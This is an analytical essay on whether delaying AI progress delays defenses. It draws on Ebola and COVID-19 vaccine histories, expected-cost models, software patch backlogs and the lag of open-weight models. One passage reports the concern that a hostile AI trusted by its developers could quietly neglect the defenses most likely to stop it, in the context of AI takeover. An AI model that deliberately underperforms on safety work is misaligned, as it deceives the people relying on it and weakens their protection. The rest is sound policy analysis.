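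He thinks people could install these defenses quickly because the same AI progress that creates the danger would make installation easier. If the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, he writes, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He concedes that some of this would be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. Quick installation also depends on the hostile AI not controlling everyone's security forces, networks and sources of information.

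Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects much less. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay for discussion. Yudkowsky replied there that he had not yet read the essay, but asked why, if defensive AI stays ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. He added that even COVID-19 had not led to governments shutting down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, "let alone massive investment in fast preemptive defenses".

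The Ebola record mostly supports Yudkowsky's view of the period before a crisis. A vaccine that worked in monkeys went nine years without a human trial and was nearly canceled. Developers finished the Zaire vaccine after the West African epidemic, but no Bundibugyo vaccine had yet been approved when that virus killed thousands.

Yet people did invest in defenses after outbreaks. International agencies have managed an Ebola vaccine stockpile since 2021, and by July 2026 they had allocated more than 56,000 doses to outbreaks. Another 167,000 had gone to preventive campaigns for health and frontline workers. Uganda's 2022 outbreak led to the system that made the 2025 trial so fast. But this spending mostly prepared for the virus that had just struck, so it would help little against a first attack with something new.

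Buterin's optimism is about a future with much more capable technology, so past outbreaks can't refute it. But they do cast doubt on the assumption that a society with the means to defend itself will use them. Canada, for example, could easily have afforded to test its vaccine in people before 2014, but didn't.

The two men's positions on slowing AI are not the ones this disagreement would suggest. Buterin says slowing superintelligent AI is "still good" because it gives society more time to prepare. In his earlier essay *d/acc* (2025), he considered building the capacity to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He argued that a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

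Ebola provides a modest test of that idea. Human trials advanced more in ten months of urgency than in the previous nine years, but only because a few people had already made 1,350 doses while others were complacent. A pause in AI would help defenders most if they treated it as an emergency, but an announced slowdown might make the danger feel less pressing.

In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, feared that defenders would lose if their AI lagged a hostile one by six months. Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag seemed fine, because building physical infrastructure takes years and a takeover would too. His argument resembles the slow-adoption argument, and it assumes that the attacker is also delayed. In reply to a similar argument, Kokotajlo said that a hostile AI trusted by its developers could quietly neglect the defenses most likely to stop it. In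 that case, faster AI progress would not give people the defenses they expected.

### What the faster responses had in common

The wait was shortest in Uganda, where researchers had both a candidate vaccine and a plan for testing it. Having only one of these helped much less. Canada had doses in 2013 but no human trials, and seven months passed between Guinea's report and the first injection. Oxford had a way to make doses almost at once but needed more than six months to start an efficacy trial.

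The preparation also had to match the threat. Ervebo had passed all the usual tests for a vaccine, but against a different virus, so officials could learn only during the outbreak whether it worked against the new one. The gap was even larger for hydroxychloroquine, a familiar drug that nobody had shown to work against COVID-19.

In the Ebola cases, someone also had to pay for the unprofitable work between a promising animal result and a trial in people. Canada's laboratory did this work on a small budget, and that let human trials begin in 2014. Nobody had finished the same work for Bundibugyo by May 2026. More AI-designed candidates would not have helped unless someone had also paid to test them.

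A defense also has to arrive before the outbreak ends. The Guinea trial took place at the end of its epidemic, and the 2018 vaccination campaign began after most of the confirmed cases. In a fast outbreak, delaying the last missing step by a few months can therefore waste years of preparation. If that step is a design that only better AI can produce, delaying the AI does a lot of harm. But in most of these outbreaks, the missing step was a human trial that someone could have run years earlier.

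## Valuing a defense that is ready before a crisis

Canada had 1,350 doses of Ebola vaccine in 2013, but they protected nobody that year. Judged by its uptake then, the vaccine would have looked worthless nine months before Guinea reported dozens of deaths. A ready defense is like fire insurance, which is worth buying even though it pays nothing in a year without a fire. Low uptake today therefore can't show that delaying a defense would do little harm. The harm depends on how likely a crisis is while the defense is missing and how much damage the defense would have prevented.

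### The expected cost of a delay

A rough estimate multiplies five factors:

expected cost = h × D × r × u × V

- h is the yearly chance of a crisis.
- D is the delay in years.
- r is the chance that the delayed AI capability would have yielded a ready defense in time.
- u is the chance that the emergency loosens the remaining constraints enough for people to use it.
- V is the harm the defense would then prevent.

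Suppose h is 2%, the delay is one year, r is 0.3, u is 0.5 and V is $1 trillion. The chance that a crisis falls in the year when the defense is missing is 2%, and the chance that the defense would otherwise have existed and been used is 15%. Multiplying these gives a 0.3% chance of losing $1 trillion, or an expected cost of $3 billion, which is less than 40 cents per person worldwide. The delay does no harm in 997 cases out of 1,000, so people who look back on a delay will usually conclude that it was harmless.

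If u is zero, the answer is zero, however large the other factors are. In the pure form of the slow-adoption argument, u is zero because the later stages block the defense even in an emergency. The COVID-19 vaccines show that u is not always zero, but a low u is plausible for a defense that takes years to build or that people refuse to use.

D and r are both easy to overstate. D is how much later the defense arrives, which may be less than the delay to AI. If the design would have joined a backlog that outlasts the delay (the free period), D is zero. The value of r should include only the probability that the delayed capability adds. If the chance of a ready defense is 70% with the new AI and 40% without it, r is 0.3.

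### Which factor decides the answer

Doubling any of the five factors doubles the cost, but some factors are more uncertain than others. The table starts from the example and changes one factor at a time.

| Factor | Value in the example | Range tried | Expected cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 2% a year | 1% to 3% | $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion |
| D | 1 year | 2 months to 10 years | $0.5 billion to $30 billion |
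| r | 0.3 | 0.01 to 0.6 | $0.1 billion to $6 billion |
| u | 0.5 | 0 to 0.9 | $0 to $5.4 billion |
| V | $1 trillion | $0.1 trillion to $14 trillion | $0.3 billion to $42 billion |

The ranges for h and the top of the range for V come from published estimates of pandemic risk and losses. The ranges for r and u are guesses. For a crisis on the scale of COVID-19, h matters least, because estimates of it differ only about threefold. A large V can make the cost large, but if r or u is tiny, the cost is small even when V is enormous. Most disagreements about whether a delay is cheap should therefore be about r and u.

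The $30 billion estimate for a ten-year delay is probably too low, because it assumes that only one defense is missing throughout. A long halt would also hold back what AI would have produced in each later year. Suppose each year of progress would have added another defense, able to prevent a further $1 trillion of harm in a crisis. People would lack one defense in the first year of the halt, two in the second and ten in the tenth. The expected cost over the ten years would be $3 billion × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or $165 billion, which is 55 times the cost of a one-year halt. The world would still be ten defenses behind when the halt ended.

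Multiplying averages also understates the expected cost, because some factors rise together. Regulators loosen more rules in a deadlier crisis, which is also when a defense prevents the most harm. Suppose half of crises are severe, with u at 0.8 and V at $1.8 trillion, and half are mild, with u at 0.2 and V at $0.2 trillion. The averages are still 0.5 and $1 trillion, but the expected cost is $4.4 billion instead of $3 billion.

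### What a vaccine in 100 days would have saved

In 2021, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, set a goal of having a vaccine available within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine took about three times as long. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) estimated what meeting the goal would have saved.

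They fitted a model of how the virus spreads to excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. Then they reran the model with vaccination starting on April 20, 2020, 100 days after the genome became public and 232 days earlier than in reality. In the main scenario, each country vaccinated people at its actual pace and kept its actual restrictions.

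| Scenario, with vaccination from April 20, 2020 | Deaths averted by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|
| Actual pace of vaccination, actual restrictions | 8.33 million |
| Actual pace, restrictions lifted earlier | 5.76 million |
| More manufacturing and stronger health systems, actual restrictions | 11.01 million |
| More manufacturing and stronger health systems, restrictions lifted earlier | 9.20 million |

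The 8.33 million averted deaths are 57% of the excess deaths in that period. Barnsley and colleagues value the years of life saved at $14.35 trillion, compared with $1.39 trillion for avoided losses of work and $63 billion for avoided hospital costs. The result therefore depends mostly on the value placed on each year of life. That value rises with national income, so high-income countries account for 54% of the $14.35 trillion but only 16% of the averted deaths.

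Dividing by 232 days gives about $62 billion for each day saved. Other estimates are lower. In one, having the capacity for 1.5 billion vaccine courses a year three months sooner is worth $1.3 trillion, or about $14 billion a day. At these rates, the $1 trillion in the example is the value of a defense arriving two to ten weeks sooner.

CEPI funded the study, although the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it. They acknowledge that governments might have behaved differently if they had known a vaccine was coming, and that variants that escape immunity might have evolved earlier. The main scenario also uses optimistic assumptions about production, because the doses that started the real campaign did not exist in April 2020.

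This is an estimate of V for one crisis. It assumes that a vaccine would have been ready and that people would have been allowed to use it, so it doesn't estimate r and in effect sets u to 1. The model gives the same result whichever stage gets faster. But in 2020 design took only three days, so nearly all of the 232 days would have had to be saved in testing and production, or through earlier preparation.

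### What advance preparation returns

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) includes the probability of a crisis as well as the harm. It uses records going back to 1600 to estimate the relative frequency of small and large epidemics, and data from the most recent 20 years to estimate how often epidemics occur overall. Together these imply about a 1% chance each year of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Che and colleagues) cites another forecast, of three such pandemics a century.

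The 2023 paper values each death at $1.3 million and adds lost economic output and lost schooling. The expected loss from pandemics is then $712 billion a year, nearly three quarters of it from deaths.

The researchers compared two policies. In one, governments wait for a pandemic and then build vaccine factories as fast as they can. In the other, they spend $60 billion in advance and $5 billion a year afterwards on capacity for an extra 24 billion vaccine courses a year. Spending in advance lets the world vaccinate 70% of its people within six months, about seven months sooner than waiting. Counting only the next serious pandemic and discounting future years, the researchers found that spending in advance raises benefits by $539 billion and costs by $35 billion compared with waiting, for a net gain of $504 billion.

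If the chance of a pandemic were halved, the gain would still be $293 billion, and the chance would have to fall twentyfold before waiting became the better policy. The calculation also caps the severity of future pandemics at a high estimate for the 1918 flu. Without the cap, the gain is $1,255 billion, because much of the expected loss comes from a few extremely deadly pandemics, which an estimate of V based on a typical crisis leaves out.

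The model can also be used to check the example. Its published distribution implies a chance of about 1.5% a year for a pandemic at least half as severe as COVID-19, the threshold for starting the vaccination campaign. Undoing the discounting puts the extra harm prevented in such a pandemic at about $1.4 trillion. Having the capacity ready is therefore worth roughly $21 billion for each year of cover. In the example, h × V is $20 billion, so those two factors are about right for pandemics. (The $21 billion already allows for vaccines that fail and people who refuse them, so u should not count them again.)

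Readiness is thus worth a great deal, but Glennerster and colleagues do not measure how much of it AI would supply. They hold fixed the date of approval and an 80% chance that some vaccine works, and vary only the capacity to make it. They chose capacity because enough vaccine for 70% of the world took roughly two years to arrive, and most of that time was spent scaling up production after approval. The $504 billion is therefore a return on factories, which governments could build during an AI slowdown. According to the later chapter, a similar estimate for advance research is still in progress, but it is reasonable to suppose that the large benefits carry over. Even so, that would be the value of research in general, most of which could also continue during a slowdown.

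### Estimating r for AI

Nobody seems to have measured r for AI, so it has to be built up from smaller questions. For a vaccine, these might be:

1. Will the next pandemic come from a virus for which nobody has a good design?
2. Would the delayed AI have found a design that existing tools would miss?
3. Would someone have paid to test it before the pandemic?

If the chances are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.25, then r is 0.05 and the expected cost in the example falls from $3 billion to $500 million. Recent outbreaks suggest that an r of 0.3 is too high for vaccines, because the lack of a vaccine design was not the main obstacle for either COVID-19 or Bundibugyo.

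The answer also depends on what "ready" means. *Preparing for the 100 days mission* (Bennett and Embry, 2025) describes a plan with libraries of vaccines that have already completed phase 1 or 2 trials, factories kept ready to produce, and agreements with regulators. By Pronker and colleagues' figures, about one candidate in three gets through preclinical work and phase 1. If three candidates are all funded and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. A looser definition, such as a promising design in a database, makes r higher but u lower, because the emergency response then has to speed up the early trials as well. Combining r from the looser definition with u from the stricter one would overstate the cost.

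Funding may limit r more than design does. IPPS (2026), the secretariat that supports the 100-day goal, says that science continues to progress but political and economic support for preparedness is weaker.

The same trial durations affect when a delay does harm. Preclinical work and phase 1 take about four years on average, so a design that AI produces today would become a ready defense in about four years. If AI were delayed by a year, that defense would be missing for a year starting then. The delay would make no difference to a pandemic next year unless an emergency shortened the early trials too. The h in the formula should therefore be the chance of a crisis in that later year, which may be higher or lower than today's.

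For software, r is probably larger and the gap comes sooner, because a vendor can test a patch within weeks. It is also easier to measure. Researchers can run an older and a newer model on the same code with the same effort and count the serious flaws that only the newer one finds. For vaccines, they could give both models the same unsolved design problem and test the results in animals, which would answer the second question but not the third.

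### If the delayed capability also raises the risk

The formula assumes that a crisis is equally likely with or without the delayed AI. But a model that helps scientists design a vaccine might also help someone make a virus. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most of the experts did not expect that before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

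A rise in h can easily outweigh the value of a ready defense. If the capability adds Δh to the yearly chance of a crisis, and such a crisis does total harm H, delaying it for a year costs roughly

h × r × u × V − Δh × H

The first term is $3 billion in the example. If H is $2 trillion, twice what the defense could prevent, the two terms balance when Δh is 0.15 percentage points. This threshold is low because any extra crisis does its full harm, while the defense has only a 15% chance of existing and being used.

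Whether Δh exceeds that threshold may depend on safeguards. In a related scenario, AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, and the experts' median estimate of the annual risk rises from 0.3% to 1.25%. The estimate falls to 0.4% if AI companies prevent users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law requires sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. With H at $2 trillion, the extra risk costs $19 billion a year without these safeguards and $2 billion with them. On these numbers alone, the delay is worthwhile without the safeguards, but with them it costs $1 billion more than it saves.

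The evidence for a large Δh is thin. In a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Of those with access to mid-2025 AI models, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that after forecasters saw these results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Today's models are considerably stronger than those in the trial. The forecasters also disagreed widely before they saw the results, with the middle half of their estimates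 running from 0.005% to 1%.

The comparison also depends on the dollar value placed on a life. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI able to help many more science undergraduates make pathogens might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%. It equates this increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage, which is $12 million per death. At the $1.3 million per death that Glennerster and colleagues use, the damage would be $13 billion. Taking the cost of delay from one source and the benefit from the other could therefore reverse the conclusion about whether delay is worthwhile, even if beliefs about AI and vaccines stayed the same.

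## Checking whether the constraint will stay where it is

The length of a free period is a forecast. A backlog of 1,500 flaws will last 1,000 days only if developers keep fixing 1.5 a day for almost three years. They may speed up before then, because a long backlog gives people a reason to make fixing faster.

### From too few doses to too few takers

For months after Americans began getting COVID-19 vaccines, far more people wanted a dose than could get one. In late April 2021, KFF, a health policy research organization, estimated in *Supply vs Demand* (2021) that supply would overtake demand within two to four weeks.

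| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 14, 2020 | First US vaccinations outside trials |
| January 31, 2021 | Companies have released 63.7 million doses |
| April 19, 2021 | Every state has opened vaccination to all adults |
| April 21, 2021 | President Biden announces 200 million shots given |
| May 5, 2021 | KFF's earliest projected date for everyone who wants a first dose to have had one |

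The shot total comes from a speech quoted in Dawid (2021), *The Pandemic's Next Phase in the U.S*. KFF made the projection by using a poll to estimate how many people were waiting for a shot and dividing by the number of doses given each day. *US will run out of enthusiastic vaccine recipients soon, KFF predicts*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 61% of adults, or 157 million people, had been vaccinated by March 21 or wanted to be as soon as possible. At 1.7 million doses a day, clinics would reach the last of them in sixteen days, which implies that about 27 million were still waiting. KFF (2021) calculated that the queue would last 22 to 28 days if a third to a half of those who preferred to "wait and see" changed their minds.

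These forecasts put the change about five months after the first vaccinations, though KFF warned that trouble getting appointments could delay it. In January, a factory that shipped a million doses one month late left a million people waiting. In late May, the same delay would have made little difference in the United States, though it would still have mattered in countries that had hardly any vaccine.

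### Canonical's faster releases

Ubuntu is a version of the Linux operating system that Canonical publishes with thousands of other programs. When developers fix a flaw in the kernel, the core of the system, most Ubuntu users wait for Canonical to test and release the fix.

Canonical has changed its Ubuntu kernel release schedule twice. It used to release kernels every three weeks, but urgent flaws and faults found in testing often forced it to extend a cycle (Canonical, *Ubuntu Kernel 4/2 SRU Cycle Announcement*). It moved to a four-week cycle for ordinary updates and a two-week cycle for serious security fixes. In May 2026 it started a security cycle early to deal with a flaw nicknamed Copy Fail (Canonical, *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule*, 2026). In September it merged the two schedules into one, with a two-week cycle starting every week. Canonical's *Accelerating delivery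 of CVE fixes with a new Kernel release strategy* attributes this change to AI-driven growth in the number of published flaws.

AI is only part of the reason for the flood of Linux bugs. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) also quotes Canonical's explanation that the kernel's developers began assigning public flaw identifiers to thousands of bugs because they reasoned that almost any kernel bug could be a security problem. Some of the bugs now being counted would therefore once have had no identifier.

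Help Net Security's *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule* (2026) describes the new process. In the first week, Canonical builds the kernels and checks that they boot. In the second, it tests them on certified hardware. It still tests every release fully, so the time saved comes from less waiting. If the old four-week cycles ran end to end, an ordinary fix that just missed the cutoff took up to eight weeks to come out, and now takes up to three. The longest wait for an urgent fix fell less, from four weeks to three.

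For the most dangerous flaws, releasing the fix was probably not the constraint anyway. In *Beyond Mythos* (Sandecki, 2026), Canonical says it aims to prepare, test and release the most vital updates within 24 hours on average. If it comes close to that target, a delay in finding such a flaw delays the fix by nearly as much.

Weekly kernel releases also give technicians more to install. A hospital that restarts its servers once a month will skip three releases out of four, so it benefits less from the faster schedule. Canonical also sells a service called Livepatch that partly solves this problem by applying kernel fixes without a restart. The new schedule gets finished fixes to users sooner, but it isn't by itself evidence that Canonical fixes more flaws.

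### Faster coding, slower checking

Repair could speed up much more if AI wrote the code. The best evidence of what happens then comes from ordinary software companies.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. They counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the product. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase would have happened without AI, and their main estimate is that AI itself multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46.

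The number of pull requests at the company more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

So review became the constraint, and the company got around it by checking less. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects. The same pattern in a security pipeline would shorten the free period, because patches would come out faster. It is less clear that users would be safer, because more than half of the AI-written patches in 1Password's test failed.

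This company may also be unusual, since it put no limit on spending for AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound. But review is thinner elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations with AI projects and finds fewer human comments per thousand lines of code for every type of pull request.

Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code collections the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. This is a reason to doubt that AI will clear the open-source backlog, because many of the flaws it finds in open-source software are in old code. The newer collections also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the whole explanation.

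Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied whether AI tools also increased the release and use of software, with data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. With all three generations of AI tools, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in the stores they checked, but total use of new apps did not rise. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) reports a similar result for established software, finding that the 1,500 most downloaded Python packages had a median of five or six releases a year from 2018 to 2025.

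Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by how poorly AI's output substitutes for human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where anything below 1 means that more of one input can't make up for a shortage of the other. A simple version of their formula, with equal weights chosen here for illustration, is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is what AI supplies, H is human effort and Y is output. If A and H both start at 1, then doubling A raises output by 21%, and making A infinite raises it by only 26%.

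Still, the increase in releases grew with each step, from 10% with tools that only complete lines of code to 30% with all the tools in use. Demirer and colleagues say the constraint may loosen further if future models write code that needs less review.

### A free period that shrinks

Suppose repair capacity in the software example starts at 1.5 fixes a day and doubles every six months. If discovery stops completely, the backlog of 1,500 lasts about 413 days instead of 1,000. In general, if capacity starts at s and doubles every d days,

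free period = d × log₂(1 + (B × ln 2) / (s × d))

| Repair capacity doubles | Free period of a full halt |
|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 days |
| Every two years | 703 days |
| Every year | 561 days |
| Every six months | 413 days |
| Every three months | 283 days |

A bigger backlog extends the free period by much less when capacity is growing. At constant capacity, tripling the backlog to 4,500 flaws triples the free period to 3,000 days. If capacity doubles every six months, the same increase extends it only from 413 days to 663, because developers clear the extra flaws later, when they are working faster.

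Maintainers' repair rate about doubled in 2026, to 3.2 fixes a day. One doubling is weak evidence of a trend, especially because few reports get fixed in the first weeks of any program. But if the rate kept doubling every six months, the backlog of about 4,500 in November would last 16 months after a halt, rather than nearly four years at the current rate.

The free period also leaves out what happens after the halt. Suppose discovery normally runs at 25 flaws a day, and repair capacity again starts at 1.5 a day and doubles every six months. Here is the effect of halting discovery for the first year only.

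| By the end of | Total fixes, no halt | Total fixes, one-year halt | Fixes behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,185 | 1,185 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 5,924 | 5,924 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 24,881 | 19,750 | 5,131 |
| Year 4 | 38,000 | 28,875 | 9,125 |

Developers fix as many flaws during the halt and the year after it as they would have without it. During the third year, they run out of known flaws to fix, sooner than they would have otherwise. From then on, they can fix flaws only as people and AI systems find them, and they end up a full year of discoveries behind.

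This result depends on repair overtaking discovery, which takes a 17-fold rise in repair capacity. Volunteer maintainers may never achieve that, but a large vendor plausibly could, since Microsoft's monthly fixes rose twelvefold between March and September. People could also make up some of the lost year by searching harder afterwards, if they noticed they were behind.

Pacing would lose less than a halt, but its effect could last longer. If a model comes out a year late, its successor probably will too. A one-year delay that starts while repair is the constraint may still be slowing discovery three years later, when repair is no longer the constraint.

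### Constraints that tighten again

Downstream capacity can also shrink, as it did when the leading scientists left Canada's Ebola vaccine project. If repair capacity in the software example halved every six months, developers would make about 395 fixes in total and never clear the backlog of 1,500. By the formula, discovery could then stop permanently without reducing the number of fixes. But users would be left with about 1,100 unfixed flaws, so the fact that a long pause would lose no fixes is not by itself good news.

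Emergency measures are especially likely to lapse. Programmers who moved to security repairs during a wave of attacks will go back to building features. A flaw that would have been fixed within days during the emergency will go to the back of the ordinary queue if it is found three months later.

For vaccines, a US emergency authorization ends with the emergency declaration. Suppose a trial would have reached the required two months of follow-up one month before the declaration ended. If the vaccine's design comes two months later, the trial reaches that point a month too late, and the developer has to wait for the six months of follow-up that a license normally needs. A two-month delay upstream has then postponed the first use by six months. (The vaccine that arrived on time would lose its authorization too when the declaration ended, unless it had a license by then.)

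### Starting early enough

A constraint matters for a new design only if it still exists when the design reaches it. By Pronker and colleagues' averages, a vaccine that enters preclinical work today will reach the regulator in about nine and a half years, so today's queue there is almost no help in predicting whether that vaccine will have to wait.

The latest safe starting date is the date when people could use the defense, minus the time needed to prepare it. Suppose a government expects that in five years it will have a network that can start large vaccine trials within days of an outbreak. A candidate takes about four years to get through preclinical work and phase 1, so its design has to be finished within a year to be ready in time. Delaying the design by one year would therefore not hold up the trials, but delaying it by two would leave the network with no candidate to test in its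 first year.

If the network were ready in two years instead, the design would already be two years late. Software leaves much more time. Tuskira estimates that it takes three to five months to get from a private report to an installed fix, so people could wait about a year and a half to find a flaw and still have the fix in place in two years. The same upstream delay can therefore harm vaccines but not patches, even if both pipelines are slow now and speed up on the same date.

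### Signs that the constraint is moving

Several measurements would show that a downstream stage is catching up, though each can mislead.

| Sign | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repair gains on discovery | Fixes per day as a share of new real flaws per day | Removing duplicates changes the count of new flaws |
| The backlog shrinks | Count the serious flaws separately | Maintainers may close reports without fixing anything |
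| Repairs take less time | The share of each month's reports fixed within 90 days | A median that covers only fixed flaws leaves out those still waiting |
| Downstream capacity sits idle | Maintainers ask for more reports, or clinics can't fill appointments | People may be on holiday, or the reports may be too poor to use |

The first sign is already changing in the software figures. Maintainers fixed about 6 flaws for every 100 that Anthropic reported to them in the spring, and about 15 for every 100 from May to November. The backlog tripled over the same period.

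A growing backlog can therefore hide the change. In the example without a halt, the backlog grows for two years, peaks at nearly 14,000 flaws, and disappears 13 months later. Someone who waited for it to shrink before restarting upstream work would have about a year's notice, which is enough for software but not for a vaccine.

During the vaccine shortage, KFF could see that it was ending because it asked people whether they wanted a dose. The equivalent for software would be to ask maintainers how many more good reports they could handle each month, and to ask again after they get new tools or staff.

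## Comparing the delay to defenders with the delay to attackers

A slowdown in AI progress that delays a patch by three months may leave a hospital no worse off if it also delays attackers by three months. Attackers have to find a flaw, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in) and choose targets, and AI can help with each step.

Kapoor and Narayanan made much of the case that AI spreads slowly. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that attackers can skip the slow process by which organizations adopt a technology. Slower AI progress could therefore help defenders, who need more time, but Kapoor and Narayanan don't draw that conclusion. They think that restricting access to AI gains a few months at most, and that governments should use those months to make hospitals, schools and power grids harder to damage.

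### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner notes that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. An attacker who wants to shut down a power grid needs only a model good enough for that job. Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

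Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch the large enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a plot of land. She therefore thinks that trying to permanently stop a dangerous capability from spreading would be invasive and ineffective.

She proposes instead using the adaptation buffer, the period before a dangerous capability becomes widely available, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest AI into widely used security software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Most of these don't require better AI, so pacing wouldn't delay them.

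Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They point out that controlling who gets a capability becomes harder as more developers can build it, and that such control blocks helpful uses as well as harmful ones.

Toner wants to lengthen the buffer with limited restrictions that delay wide availability and with tests that reveal dangerous capabilities earlier. She warns that the buffer may still be too short. If very fast progress brought several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she would be pessimistic about society's chances of coping. That is a reason to want slower progress overall, although her essay is about restricting access and doesn't discuss pacing.

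### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it and remove its safeguards. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly measures the buffer.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). In tests between January and September 2025, the institute had found a lag of six to ten months. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), published in June, estimated a lag of about eight months based on past trends.

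The July estimate is based on limited evidence. The institute published no model-by-model breakdown of the 2025 figures, and its tests of longer attacks used only a few simulated networks. The estimate also measures the lag between release dates, so it leaves out the extra time defenders get when a company gives them a model before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

An average lag can also hide large differences in what the models can do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint UK and US test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July.

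| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining full control of a program through 41 recent flaws in a browser component | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed attacks on that network, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them. By these results, open-weight models could already sometimes break into a weakly defended company without human help, but they were far behind the closed models at writing the most serious exploits. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run Kimi K3, so until someone produces a smaller version, most lone attackers and most small hospitals won't have the equipment for it.

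### Slowing everyone or only the leaders

Suppose followers trail the leading developers by six months, attackers use the followers' models, and a pacing agreement halves the leaders' speed. The table shows how much warning defenders would get for three capabilities: one the leaders have today, one they would normally reach in three months, and one they would normally reach in six.

| Who slows down | Buffer for today's capability | Buffer for the three-month capability | Buffer for the six-month capability |
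|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Leaders, to half speed | 6 months | 3 months | None |
| Leaders to half speed, followers to three-quarters | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Everyone, to half speed | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

If only the leaders slow down, attackers get every capability on the same date as before, but defenders get the later ones after a delay. The leaders would reach the capability they would otherwise have had in six months only after a year, when the followers do, so defenders would have no time to use it before attackers get it.

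If everyone slows to half speed, defenders also get new capabilities later, but attackers are delayed more. For example, a hospital that needs eight months to prepare for a new kind of attack would be two months too late without the slowdown, but would have four months to spare with it.

The third row is included because followers partly depend on leaders. They can train their models on a leading model's answers (distillation) and copy published techniques. A slowdown among leaders would probably slow them somewhat, though no source here measures by how much. In that row the buffer grows at first, then shrinks, and disappears after two years.

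This suggests that who a pacing agreement covers matters more than how strict it is. A mild slowdown that included the main open-weight developers could leave defenders better off than a severe one that excluded them. It also supports Amodei's wish to bring authoritarian governments into coordination as far as possible.

### Organizations with weak security

The buffer is most useful to organizations that take a long time to prepare. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call these "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release, and only 40% used two-factor authentication.

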